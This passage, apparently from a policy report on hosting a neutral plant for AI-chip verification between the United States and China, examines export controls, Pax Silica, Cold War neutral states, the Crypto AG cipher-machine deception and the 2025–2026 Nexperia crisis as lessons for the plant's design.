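The same defence package includes the Chip Security Act, which Eastland says would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. This basic form of hardware monitoring would be designed and controlled by one side, so Chinese buyers would have no more reason to trust it than American companies would have to trust a Chinese device.

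### China's controls and the January 2027 deadlines

China's power comes mostly from refining. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts the country's share of rare-earth refining at more than 90 percent. Since April 2025, China has required exporters to get a licence for each shipment of any of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. These rules are still in force and apply whatever kind of chip the buyer makes.

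In October 2025 China went further and claimed control over some goods made abroad. Its commerce ministry planned to require a Chinese licence for certain foreign magnets, other materials and parts if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A $10,000 motor containing $10 of these rare earths could have needed a licence. The rule also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the American rule covers goods made with American technology. Officials were to review exports for logic chips at 14 nanometres and below case by case. A 28-nanometre line would have been exempt from this review but still subject to the rest of the rule.

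The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 and never did. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. China has separately suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, as VOA reports in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It still requires ordinary licensing for these minerals and bans their sale to the American military.

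The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 in return for the rare-earth suspension. The rule would extend the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, counting their direct and indirect holdings together, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). It was due to return on 10 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security postponed it to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), without changing the rule's terms. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the exchange of suspensions and notes that the bureau can bring the rule back without further notice.

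American export rules could restrict an obvious design for a shared plant. If the United States and China each took half the shares, and China held its half through SMIC or other companies on the Entity List, listed parties would own 50 percent of the plant, which is enough that every supplier under American rules would need a licence to deal with it. China could avoid this by holding its shares through an unlisted public body or by taking only 49 percent, but it might object to choosing its shareholders to suit an American list.

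IO+ reports that in 2026 China also adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A toolmaker under contract to a partly Chinese plant might therefore have to break either American or Chinese law. China had already shown in 2025 that it could disrupt buyers of even ordinary chips, when it halted exports from the Chinese factory of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia.

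### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

While these suspensions ran, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of US partners, in December 2025. The small initial group included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026. That summer the coalition had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

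Only some of them have signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The signatories that day were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia. According to Anews, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week. They had apparently not yet done so by 25 November, when a Chinese state newspaper still described the declaration as the work of the United States and nine partners. The Commission had earlier objected to vague definitions and possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*.

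The declaration is not legally binding and does not commit its signatories to spending money. They agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and they plan working groups on supply chains, security and other subjects. Sensitive technologies include knowledge, materials, components and the means of producing them, according to the text printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control".

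A verification plant would contain many such technologies and would have to show them to Chinese inspectors to serve its purpose. But the declaration doesn't name China or define undue access. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, notes that the declaration is concerned with acquisitions that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage. A host could reasonably decide that inspectors admitted under a treaty with the United States were not hostile actors. It would be wise to write this into the treaty, because a working group might later agree on stricter practices.

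China's foreign ministry responded on 16 November that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it did not mean to isolate any country. But in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg has described the coalition as part of an effort to win an AI race and make American-led systems the global default. By August Washington was preparing to tell 35 governments to choose between its coalition and China's, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

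China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July. It has 37 members, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Russia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The division is not complete, as Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Within days of signing the declaration, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI with Chinese leaders.

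Membership of Pax Silica therefore doesn't seem to disqualify a host in China's view, at least for talks and trade. Hosting a verification plant would require much more trust, because China would have to believe that the host would keep admitting Chinese inspectors and shipping chips even if the United States told it to stop. A country that has promised to coordinate its technology controls with the United States is at a disadvantage in earning that trust, and signing the San Francisco Declaration adds to the disadvantage. But if China refused every member of the coalition, it would rule out most of the plausible hosts, including the Netherlands, Germany, Singapore, India and the Gulf states most active in AI.

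Staying out of Pax Silica would not free a host country from American export controls either. On the day Singapore signed the declaration, the bureau released a rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion. One of the four is Malaysia, which has not joined Pax Silica. The rule exempts certain buyers with American headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An internationally owned plant in Singapore or Malaysia would probably not qualify, so it would need American permission to import the AI chips used to test its verification chips.

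## Neutral states under pressure, and Crypto AG

Switzerland, Sweden and Austria stayed outside NATO throughout the Cold War, yet all three helped the United States keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. They did so largely because they needed American supplies, and they told the public little about it. A neutral host for a verification plant could come under the same pressure, perhaps from both rivals at once. The closest precedent for trusted hardware from a neutral country is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines and was secretly owned by two foreign intelligence services.

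### What neutrality requires

In international law, neutrality is a set of duties that apply when other states are at war. The Hague Conventions of 1907 forbid a neutral state from joining the fighting or letting either side use its territory. Its private companies may sell arms to the warring states, but if the government restricts those sales, it must restrict them equally for both sides. A permanently neutral state such as Switzerland must also avoid peacetime commitments that would draw it into a future war, above all a military alliance.

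Political non-alignment is a broader policy of keeping out of rival blocs. Each government decides what its non-alignment means and can abandon it, as Sweden did when it joined NATO in 2024. Austria put its neutrality into its constitution in 1955, promising never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases on its territory. Country Studies describes this model as looser than Switzerland's. Austria joined the United Nations, also in 1955.

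Commercial even-handedness means selling to both sides on the same terms. A verification plant would need this most, because it would have to keep supplying American and Chinese data centres through every trade dispute. But neutrality law doesn't require it in peacetime. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) points out that the law placed no restrictions on the neutrals' trade during the Cold War, because it was not formally a war. A neutral country could sell a machine to the United States, refuse to sell it to the Soviet Union, and still be neutral in law. It could treat China the same way today.

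### The 1951 agreements

The United States and most of its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) in Paris in 1949 and 1950. Its members agreed on goods they would not sell to communist countries. Neutral exporters threatened this arrangement. A Swiss company could sell the Soviet Union a machine that French companies had to withhold, so France would lose the order without keeping the machine from the Soviets. Jensen-Eriksen finds that European members were unwilling to restrict goods that communist buyers could get elsewhere.

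Switzerland refused to join CoCom, but it offered to hold its exports of strategic goods to Eastern Europe at 1949 and 1950 levels. This satisfied Britain and France, but the US government wanted deeper cuts and blocked many Swiss purchases of essential American goods until the Swiss agreed to negotiate.

Harold Linder of the US State Department went to Bern in July 1951. A State Department telegram of 3 July calls the Swiss idea of "normal" trade with the East "wholly unacceptable". The disputed quotas included about $1 million of goods, such as nickel and diamonds, that Switzerland did not produce and would only have re-exported. According to a second State Department telegram, dated 4 July, Linder asked that there be no quota at all, and the Swiss replied that their special position made an embargo "impossible". Linder pointed out that the Swiss needed Western supplies to make what they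 sold in the East, and needed little from the East in return.

Linder and Jean Hotz, who led the Swiss side, reached an oral agreement later that month. Switzerland would cut its exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level, which was still a little more generous than CoCom's own limits. The Hotz-Linder agreement had a small effect on Swiss trade overall, though machine exporters suffered. The Swiss government ended it in September 1954, after CoCom relaxed its lists, but continued to restrict sales more tightly than the Soviet Union thought fair.

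Sweden promised in October 1950 not to send Western strategic goods on to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted limits on goods that Sweden made itself, and it delayed deliveries of strategic materials to Sweden to get those limits. In June 1951 the American ambassador reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official and later Secretary-General of the United Nations. Under it, Sweden would avoid selling its own strategic goods to communist countries where possible.

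The Swedish government told companies to refuse orders for goods on the CoCom lists unless it approved the sale. Companies were to hide the real reason from customers by saying they lacked capacity or raw materials. A host country could use the same excuse to slow deliveries from a verification plant, and China would find it hard to tell whether the cause was a broken machine or US pressure. Inspectors could check the excuse only if the treaty gave them access to the plant's production and stock records.

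CoCom members were sometimes freer than neutral countries. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries. Jensen-Eriksen explains that small CoCom members could join forces to block American proposals, while each neutral country negotiated with the United States alone and had to keep proving that it was reliable. This is an argument for giving the host country partners with a stake in the plant, so that it could call on them if a great power made demands.

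### Datasaab and the laws of the 1980s

In the 1970s the Swedish computer company Datasaab sold the Soviet Union an air traffic control system with American components. The US government had allowed the sale on condition that the system left out certain capabilities with military uses, but Datasaab supplied some of the forbidden parts anyway. Ericsson, the Swedish telephone company, later bought the business and in 1984 agreed to pay the United States a penalty of about $3 million.

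A company of Ericsson's size could easily pay that, but it would have struggled without American parts, which the US Commerce Department had the power to deny it. The Reagan administration also asked Congress for the power to close the American market to foreign companies that broke US export controls, according to *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports*, and Congress granted a version of this in 1985. Sweden issued an ordinance controlling high-technology trade in February 1986, a few months after Switzerland took a similar step.

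Sweden designed and assembled its own fighter aircraft, but it needed American permission to export them because they relied on American designs and parts. In 1978 the United States stopped it from selling the Viggen to India because a Swedish company had based the engine on an American design. The next Swedish fighter, the Gripen, gets nearly half of its key components and subsystems from American suppliers, according to World Politics Review's *Sweden Struggles to Balance Defense Sales, Rights Concerns*.

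Austria had more trade to lose. Eastern Europe accounted for 12 to 15 percent of its foreign trade, two to three times the share in other Western European countries, according to *Österreichischer Osthandel 1984* (1985). The United States wanted Austria to stop Western technology from passing through to the Soviet bloc, and could delay or refuse licences for the American computers and chips that Austrian companies needed. On 27 November 1984, the government presented a bill to parliament to tighten control over imported technology that suppliers did not want re-exported. Parliament passed it 15 days later.

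*Austria and COCOM* (Stankovsky, 1990) reports that Austria also required special permits for high-technology exports from 1988. In return for such controls, the United States offered easier licensing to countries outside CoCom, and Austria, Sweden and Switzerland all eventually qualified. None of them joined CoCom, and each could describe its rules as its own decision. Jensen-Eriksen cites the historian Birgit Karlsson's observation that Sweden cared more about the form of its policy and the United States more about the content. China would have to judge a host country by what it did, since its exports could change while its declaration of neutrality stayed the same.

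### How Crypto AG deceived its customers

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor of cipher machines, built up Crypto AG in Switzerland from the 1950s. The company sold to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. Many of these governments did not want to buy cipher machines from either superpower. Switzerland belonged to no alliance and seemed to have no reason to read their messages.

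The main public account of what Swiss officials knew is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. It describes how American intelligence used the company with Hagelin's consent before buying it. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly became joint owners. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993, and the CIA kept the company until it was sold and broken up in 2018.

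A cipher machine of this kind uses a secret key to generate a long stream of characters that look random, and mixes the stream with the message. A receiver with the same key generates the same stream and removes it. An eavesdropper without the key has to guess it. If a machine has 2^80 possible keys, a computer trying a billion keys a second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

The machines that GPDel calls weak generated the stream in a way that made the code much easier to break for someone who knew the method. If this knowledge narrowed the search in the example above from 2^80 keys to 2^30, the same computer would finish in about a second. The customer would not notice, because the machine would still encrypt and decrypt messages correctly. The company also made strong machines without this flaw, and its owners could decide which governments got them.

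Few Crypto AG employees knew that the company's machines were manipulated. In 1994 Swiss police interviewed a former salesman and 20 other people connected with the company, and only two could describe any manipulation from their own knowledge. Most of the engineers and assembly workers could honestly have told an inspector that they were building the machines as designed.

### What the Swiss authorities knew

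In 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken machines for foreign customers. The army's signals office advised the police to get a suspect machine from abroad and examine it, but did not obtain one until 1982. The next year, the office reported that it had found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and the user documentation, but could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It then concentrated on the security of machines used in Switzerland, which left it no resources for the police's question.

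Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. He returned to Switzerland in January 1993, and the company dismissed him that spring. His allegations in the press led to the interviews of 1994. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but they closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owner.

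The Swiss foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto AG and that it exported weak machines. When the police asked, the service said it had no evidence of foreign intelligence behind the company. It then gathered technical details so that it could break the machines itself, and from the early 2000s it did this with American consent. Only its chief and one or two colleagues knew at any time, and no defence minister learned of the arrangement until 2019.

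Swissinfo reports that the messages were useful to Switzerland, including during a hostage crisis with Libya. GPDel concludes that Swiss authorities share responsibility for Crypto AG's activities because the Swiss and American services acted by mutual agreement. The Swiss intelligence law in force in 2020 also allowed this. The Swiss service and a foreign service could jointly use a Swiss company to collect information about other countries, and the foreign service would not be committing the crime of illegal espionage. GPDel asked that the whole government at least hear of such operations and set rules for deciding on them.

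One of the host country's own agencies could therefore lawfully break a plant's promise of neutrality. To prevent this, the host agreement (the treaty between the host and the organization that runs the plant) would have to override the host's intelligence law, and even then neither rival could easily confirm that the host's intelligence service was obeying the agreement. The host might also leak information unintentionally. In 1946, American codebreakers read messages between Bern and the Swiss delegation negotiating in Washington, according to research described by ACIPSS (2021), an Austrian centre for intelligence studies.

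The Swiss economics ministry also suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies before the press exposed the affair in February 2020. That June, the government postponed its decision on 15 applications for individual licences until a criminal investigation ended. GPDel found no legal grounds for refusing them. A scandal at a verification plant could likewise lead the host to halt exports, even if neither rival asked it to.

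### Which safeguards would have worked

Integrity requires chips to match an agreed design. Crypto AG's weak machines matched their design, but the customers had never agreed to it. The safeguards that Aarne and Petrie and others propose would therefore have had very different effects.

| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the deception? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare finished devices with the design | No | The weakness was in the design |
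| Place staff from both blocs in the plant | Probably not | Workers were following the design |
| Identify the real owners | Yes, if the search got that far | The police lost the trail in Liechtenstein |
| Publish the design | Probably | Customers' experts could have studied the cipher |
| Assign devices to customers at random | Largely | The owners needed to choose who got weak machines |
| Combine devices from both blocs | Yes, unless both were weak | Each would protect the message independently |

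Publication would have been the most useful of these, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find a flaw or act on it. In 2006 the US standards institute published a random-number generator that the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, had helped design. The next year two researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the design might be able to predict its output. Some products kept using it until 2013, when leaked documents greatly strengthened the suspicion that the agency could do this. For a verification chip, the two rivals would have to choose any such numbers together.

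Random assignment would have forced the CIA and the BND to weaken every machine or none. Weakening every machine would have meant giving weak ones to friendly governments too, and any of them might have discovered the flaw. The Swiss intelligence service did learn to exploit the weak machines. An American agency that put a backdoor in every verification chip would risk China finding it and using it against chips in American data centres.

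Switzerland received only strong machines, as far as GPDel could establish. The delegation attributes this partly to the government's ability to examine the equipment and influence its design. It thinks the government can do this only with a supplier that develops and builds its products in Switzerland. Other customers had to trust the seller. At a neutral plant, the United States and China would both need the access the Swiss government had, starting at the design stage.

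They would also need their own experts. In 2020 the Swiss government's cybersecurity delegate considered whether officials could test cipher machines before export. He concluded that testing would be slow, would probably not give reliable answers, and was unrealistic without the army's cryptologists, whom the defence ministry declined to provide. The host's certificate would give little assurance if the host could not or would not do the necessary testing.

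The research chief's warning in 1977 came closest to exposing the operation, but he gave it to a neutral government that had little reason to pursue it. A treaty could let employees report directly to both rivals and to the international body overseeing the plant. A Chinese agency that heard of an American backdoor would have strong reason to investigate, and it could start by examining a chip from one of its own data centres instead of waiting years to borrow one.

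### Swiss sanctions, arms exports and the 2026 vote

Switzerland began adopting the European Union's sanctions on Russia within days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The government considered this compatible with neutrality because economic sanctions are not military participation. The Swiss Federal Council's page *Neutrality Initiative* says that the country largely adopted the sanctions and that doing so supported the international order. Russian officials repeatedly criticised the decision, according to The Insider's *В Швейцарии 70% избирателей отвергли ужесточение нейтралитета*.

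Switzerland was much stricter about weapons. Foreign governments that buy Swiss arms usually have to promise not to pass them on without Swiss consent. Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft tanks, and it turned down similar requests from Denmark for armoured vehicles and from Spain for anti-aircraft guns. Swiss law barred arms exports to a country at war, and Switzerland could not make an exception for Ukraine alone without breaking the Hague rule on equal treatment.

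These refusals upset friendly buyers. In 2023 the German arms company Rheinmetall began setting up production of Gepard ammunition in Germany so that Germany would no longer need Swiss permission. In December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to relax the rules for about two dozen mostly Western countries, though opponents can force a popular vote on such a law if they collect enough signatures. The change would favour these countries over others, including China.

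A host that applied neutrality law strictly could also interrupt the supply of verification chips. If the United States or China went to war, the host might stop exports to that country, or to both if they were fighting each other. Although the chips are not weapons, a ban might cover them because some would go into data centres that serve armed forces. The treaty would have to exempt them from wartime export bans in advance.

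On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have required stricter neutrality. The vote was 70.15 percent against, with a majority against in all 26 cantons, according to Anews' *Swiss voters overwhelmingly reject initiative to enshrine stricter neutrality rules* (2026). The amendment would have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be, and banned sanctions on warring states unless the United Nations had imposed them. Russia and China can veto UN sanctions in the Security Council, as Népszava's *Rossz hírt kapott Orbán Viktor és Vlagyimir Putyin Svájcból* notes.

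Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would stay neutral and continue to decide on sanctions case by case, according to The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026). A future Swiss government could therefore join Western sanctions on China. The rejected amendment would have given China limited protection, because it banned sanctions only against states at war. Switzerland could still have followed Western restrictions in a peacetime dispute over chips.

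China does not seem to have taken offence at the vote. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) quotes Cassis and several Swiss newspapers without criticising the result. Switzerland has also kept some distance from Western policy on China, reportedly deciding in 2022 not to adopt the EU's sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. That decision is a better sign for a Swiss plant than its sanctions on Russia are, though the EU measures were small and Switzerland gave up little by declining them.

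### Where neutrals held out

Finland cooperated with only part of the CoCom embargo. It had a long border with the Soviet Union, owed the Soviets heavy war reparations and sent a fifth to a quarter of its exports to communist countries in the early Cold War. Finnish officials helped the Americans keep Western strategic goods from reaching the Soviet Union through Finland. But they refused to stop selling Finland's own goods, including tankers and copper, and CoCom took many of these off its lists in 1954 and 1958.

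Jensen-Eriksen shows that Washington tolerated this partly because too much pressure might have damaged the Finnish economy and pushed the country towards the Soviet Union. A host can more easily refuse a great power's demand when the host's collapse would also hurt that power. A verification plant would have some of this protection, but only for as long as both rivals valued the treaty.

The neutrals also kept much of their Eastern trade. During the Korean War they supplied roughly half of what non-communist countries sold to the socialist countries of Europe, and their share was still close to 40 percent at the end of the 1950s. Their restrictions were looser than CoCom's, and communist governments seem to have regarded them as less dangerous trading partners. The Soviet Union correctly suspected that the neutrals leaned towards the West, but kept buying from them. A supplier can evidently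 be useful to both sides without either fully trusting it. That may be enough for ordinary machinery, but a verification chip is of little use to a buyer who distrusts it.

Neutral countries have inspected weapons for opposing sides that included the United States and China. The Korean armistice of 1953 banned both sides from bringing in additional weapons, and a commission of four neutral nations sent teams to ports and other entry points to check. The American-led United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose forces had not fought in Korea.

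The inspections lasted less than three years. The United Nations Command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of preventing real checks in the North, where the Swedes and Swiss could not investigate without the other two members' agreement. In 1956 the Command made the teams leave the South. Swiss and Swedish officers are still at the border village of Panmunjom, but they no longer check weapons. If each rival chose half the inspectors at a verification plant, the treaty would need to let either half examine a chip without the other's consent.

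## Nexperia, 2025 to 2026

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese technology company Wingtech, makes transistors and other simple chips, many of them for cars. Over six days in autumn 2025, the American, Dutch and Chinese governments each imposed measures that affected Nexperia, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. The case is the best recent evidence of what could happen to a European chip plant caught between the United States and China.

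Nexperia began as part of Philips, and Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Its headquarters are in Nijmegen and its largest factory is in Hamburg. Nexperia processes most of its wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom, then ships them to its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines for packaging, much of which takes place in China.

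### Trouble over a Chinese owner

In 2022 the British government retroactively blocked Nexperia's purchase of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip plant in Wales, on national security grounds, and Nexperia had to sell the plant. In late 2023 Nexperia's managers asked the Dutch economics ministry to help the company gain recognition as Dutch, as van Gerven (2025) reports in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*. They planned an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech and Nexperia's chief executive, rejected these plans as "unacceptable", according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025).

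The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List on 2 December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to Nexperia because Wingtech owned all of it. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The law lets the government secure supplies of essential goods during war, the threat of war, or exceptional circumstances.

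For up to a year, the order allowed Karremans to block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or survival. He did not take over the company, and normal production was supposed to continue. He kept the order secret until other parties revealed it on 12 October. Two days later, he wrote to parliament that Zhang had been improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, 2025).

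Some of Nexperia's directors had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run. By 7 October the court had suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares through a subsidiary but could no longer outvote the administrator. The court left Wingtech one share so it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

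According to the judgment, Zhang had made Nexperia order as much as $200 million of wafers in 2025 from WSS, a Shanghai company he controlled, although the company needed only $70 million to $80 million worth. He had also taken banking powers away from senior finance staff and given them to people with no financial experience. The judges said that this conduct "borders on recklessness" (quoted in Carter, 2025, *Chipmaker Nexperia says banned from exporting from China*).

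### What US officials told the Dutch government

The judgment also quotes minutes of a meeting on 12 June 2025 between Dutch officials and the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The Americans said it was a problem that Nexperia's chief executive was still its Chinese owner. According to the minutes, they considered it "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" for Nexperia to qualify for an exemption from the Entity List.

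Karremans told parliament that he had acted without consulting any other country or taking instructions from one. Several members doubted this. In the debate of 4 December 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, Laurens Dassen said it was almost unimaginable that the United States had not been actively involved. Pieter Grinwis asked whether the order was connected to the American rule issued the day before it.

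The minutes show what Washington wanted and that the Dutch government knew this more than three months before the order, but not that Washington asked for the order. It may not have needed to, because the threat of restrictions already gave the Dutch government and Nexperia's managers a strong reason to remove Zhang. The United States could put the same pressure on a neutral plant by telling the host country that suppliers would need licences to supply it until the plant replaced a particular manager.

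### China's ban and the split

On 4 October China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Deliveries to customers required Chinese licences, and delays and uncertainty over these stopped production at some companies, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' second *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* letter (19 November 2025). The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to halt production of some cars, while Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers. Packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines continued normally but could not replace the lost supply from China.

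European factories made the wafers, but China was able to stop finished chips from reaching customers because they were packaged there. The Dutch headquarters could retaliate by withholding wafers. Nexperia's Chinese unit said that headquarters had interrupted its wafer shipments and disrupted its production. Headquarters replied that the Chinese unit had ignored its instructions. The Chinese plant needed European wafers and the European plants needed Chinese packaging, but this did not deter either side from interrupting supplies.

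It probably helped bring about a partial settlement. On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports, and three days later China's commerce ministry announced exemptions, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce announced export exemptions for goods produced by Nexperia*. Zhang did not get his post back, although Wingtech had insisted that any deal restore him to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia's Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025).

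The Dutch government had held talks with both countries, but on 19 November it was still checking reports of what they had agreed. That day Karremans suspended his order, saying that China appeared to be granting licences and that the suspension would help the negotiations. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court's measures remained in force, so the suspension did not return control to Wingtech, as Calatayud and Kirby (2025) clarified in a correction to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*.

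A verification plant that sent its wafers abroad for packaging would give the packaging country the same power over its output. If the packaging site stopped obeying headquarters, as Nexperia's did, neither rival would have much reason to trust the chips, even if they kept arriving.

### Two courts in 2026

The Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation on 11 February 2026 and kept its measures in place. It said a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia had severely disrupted production. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a court in Dongguan, in southern China, demanding 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August the Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and stakes in Chinese subsidiaries.

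Nexperia then sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China, as Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that the Chinese subsidiary is producing 12-inch wafers. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. If both succeed, the company will have split into two, and neither will be able to disrupt the other as easily as in 2025.

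On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one, Wingtech sought an end to the Dutch investigation, and in the other it sought all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company, free of charge, if the investigation continued. Wingtech could face fines of up to €300 million. It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

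The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials look for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of the rest. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake and are not currently seeking to divide the company. They also say that returning control to Wingtech, the legal owner, would put Nexperia's survival at risk because several countries have export controls that depend on who owns a chipmaker.

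### Three accounts of the crisis

| Question | Dutch government | Wingtech and the Chinese side | Nexperia's current leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the intervention? | Zhang was moving technology, money and production out of Europe | Discrimination against a Chinese investor | Zhang and Wingtech put other interests ahead of Nexperia's |
| Why did chips run short? | China's licences were slow and uncertain | Headquarters stopped sending wafers | The Chinese unit disobeyed headquarters |
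| What should happen next? | Talks with China, while the courts decide independently | Wingtech should regain full control | Officials should explore outside investment |

Zhang's lawyers portrayed him as a successful businessman steering the company through geopolitical trouble, and the threat of an American listing gives this some support. *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (IO+, 2026) reports that his lawyer revealed at a hearing in January 2026 that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories to reduce the risk of being listed. But the other executives had not been told of this plan, named Project Rainbow, and it would have left Nexperia with no production of its own in Europe. The American threat may therefore have prompted both Zhang's plans and the Dutch response to them.

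The wafer orders are harder to defend, since Nexperia was buying far more than it needed from a company that Zhang controlled. But the Amsterdam court has not made a final finding of mismanagement. It has not endorsed the minister either, and its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, says that his order played no part in the court's decision.

Karremans's claim that Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared is hard to check because much of the evidence is confidential. The order, which was meant to protect Europe's chip supply, led China to interrupt that supply within four days.

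### The five tests

Ownership was the first source of control to fail at Nexperia. The company had a single owner before the crisis, but by mid-October 2025 a Dutch minister could veto its decisions, a court-appointed director had the deciding vote, and a dispute was developing with the managers in China. The United States had no shares or board seat, but it had told the Dutch government who should not be chief executive.

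Nexperia then failed the cut-off test. China stopped exports, whereas the American restrictions never took full effect on Nexperia. They were due at the end of November, according to NL Times' *Dutch court says Nexperia's Chinese CEO was suspended over "reckless leadership"*, but Washington suspended the rule before then. The threat of these restrictions had still helped to start the fight over ownership.

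The court papers described in public reports contain no evidence that either country's intelligence service tampered with Nexperia's chips. They do suggest that removing someone's influence from a company can be hard. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Nexperia suspended a personnel employee because he might have been acting for Zhang, and that a court let the suspension stand. An intelligence service would find such an employee useful at a verification plant, because personnel staff help decide who gets hired.

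The case hardly tested plant inspection. The Dutch government had a right to be told about transfers between sites, and Wingtech's remaining share gave it access to shareholder information. Neither arrangement would let American or Chinese engineers examine a production line. The court's investigators may learn much more, but the court does not normally publish their reports.

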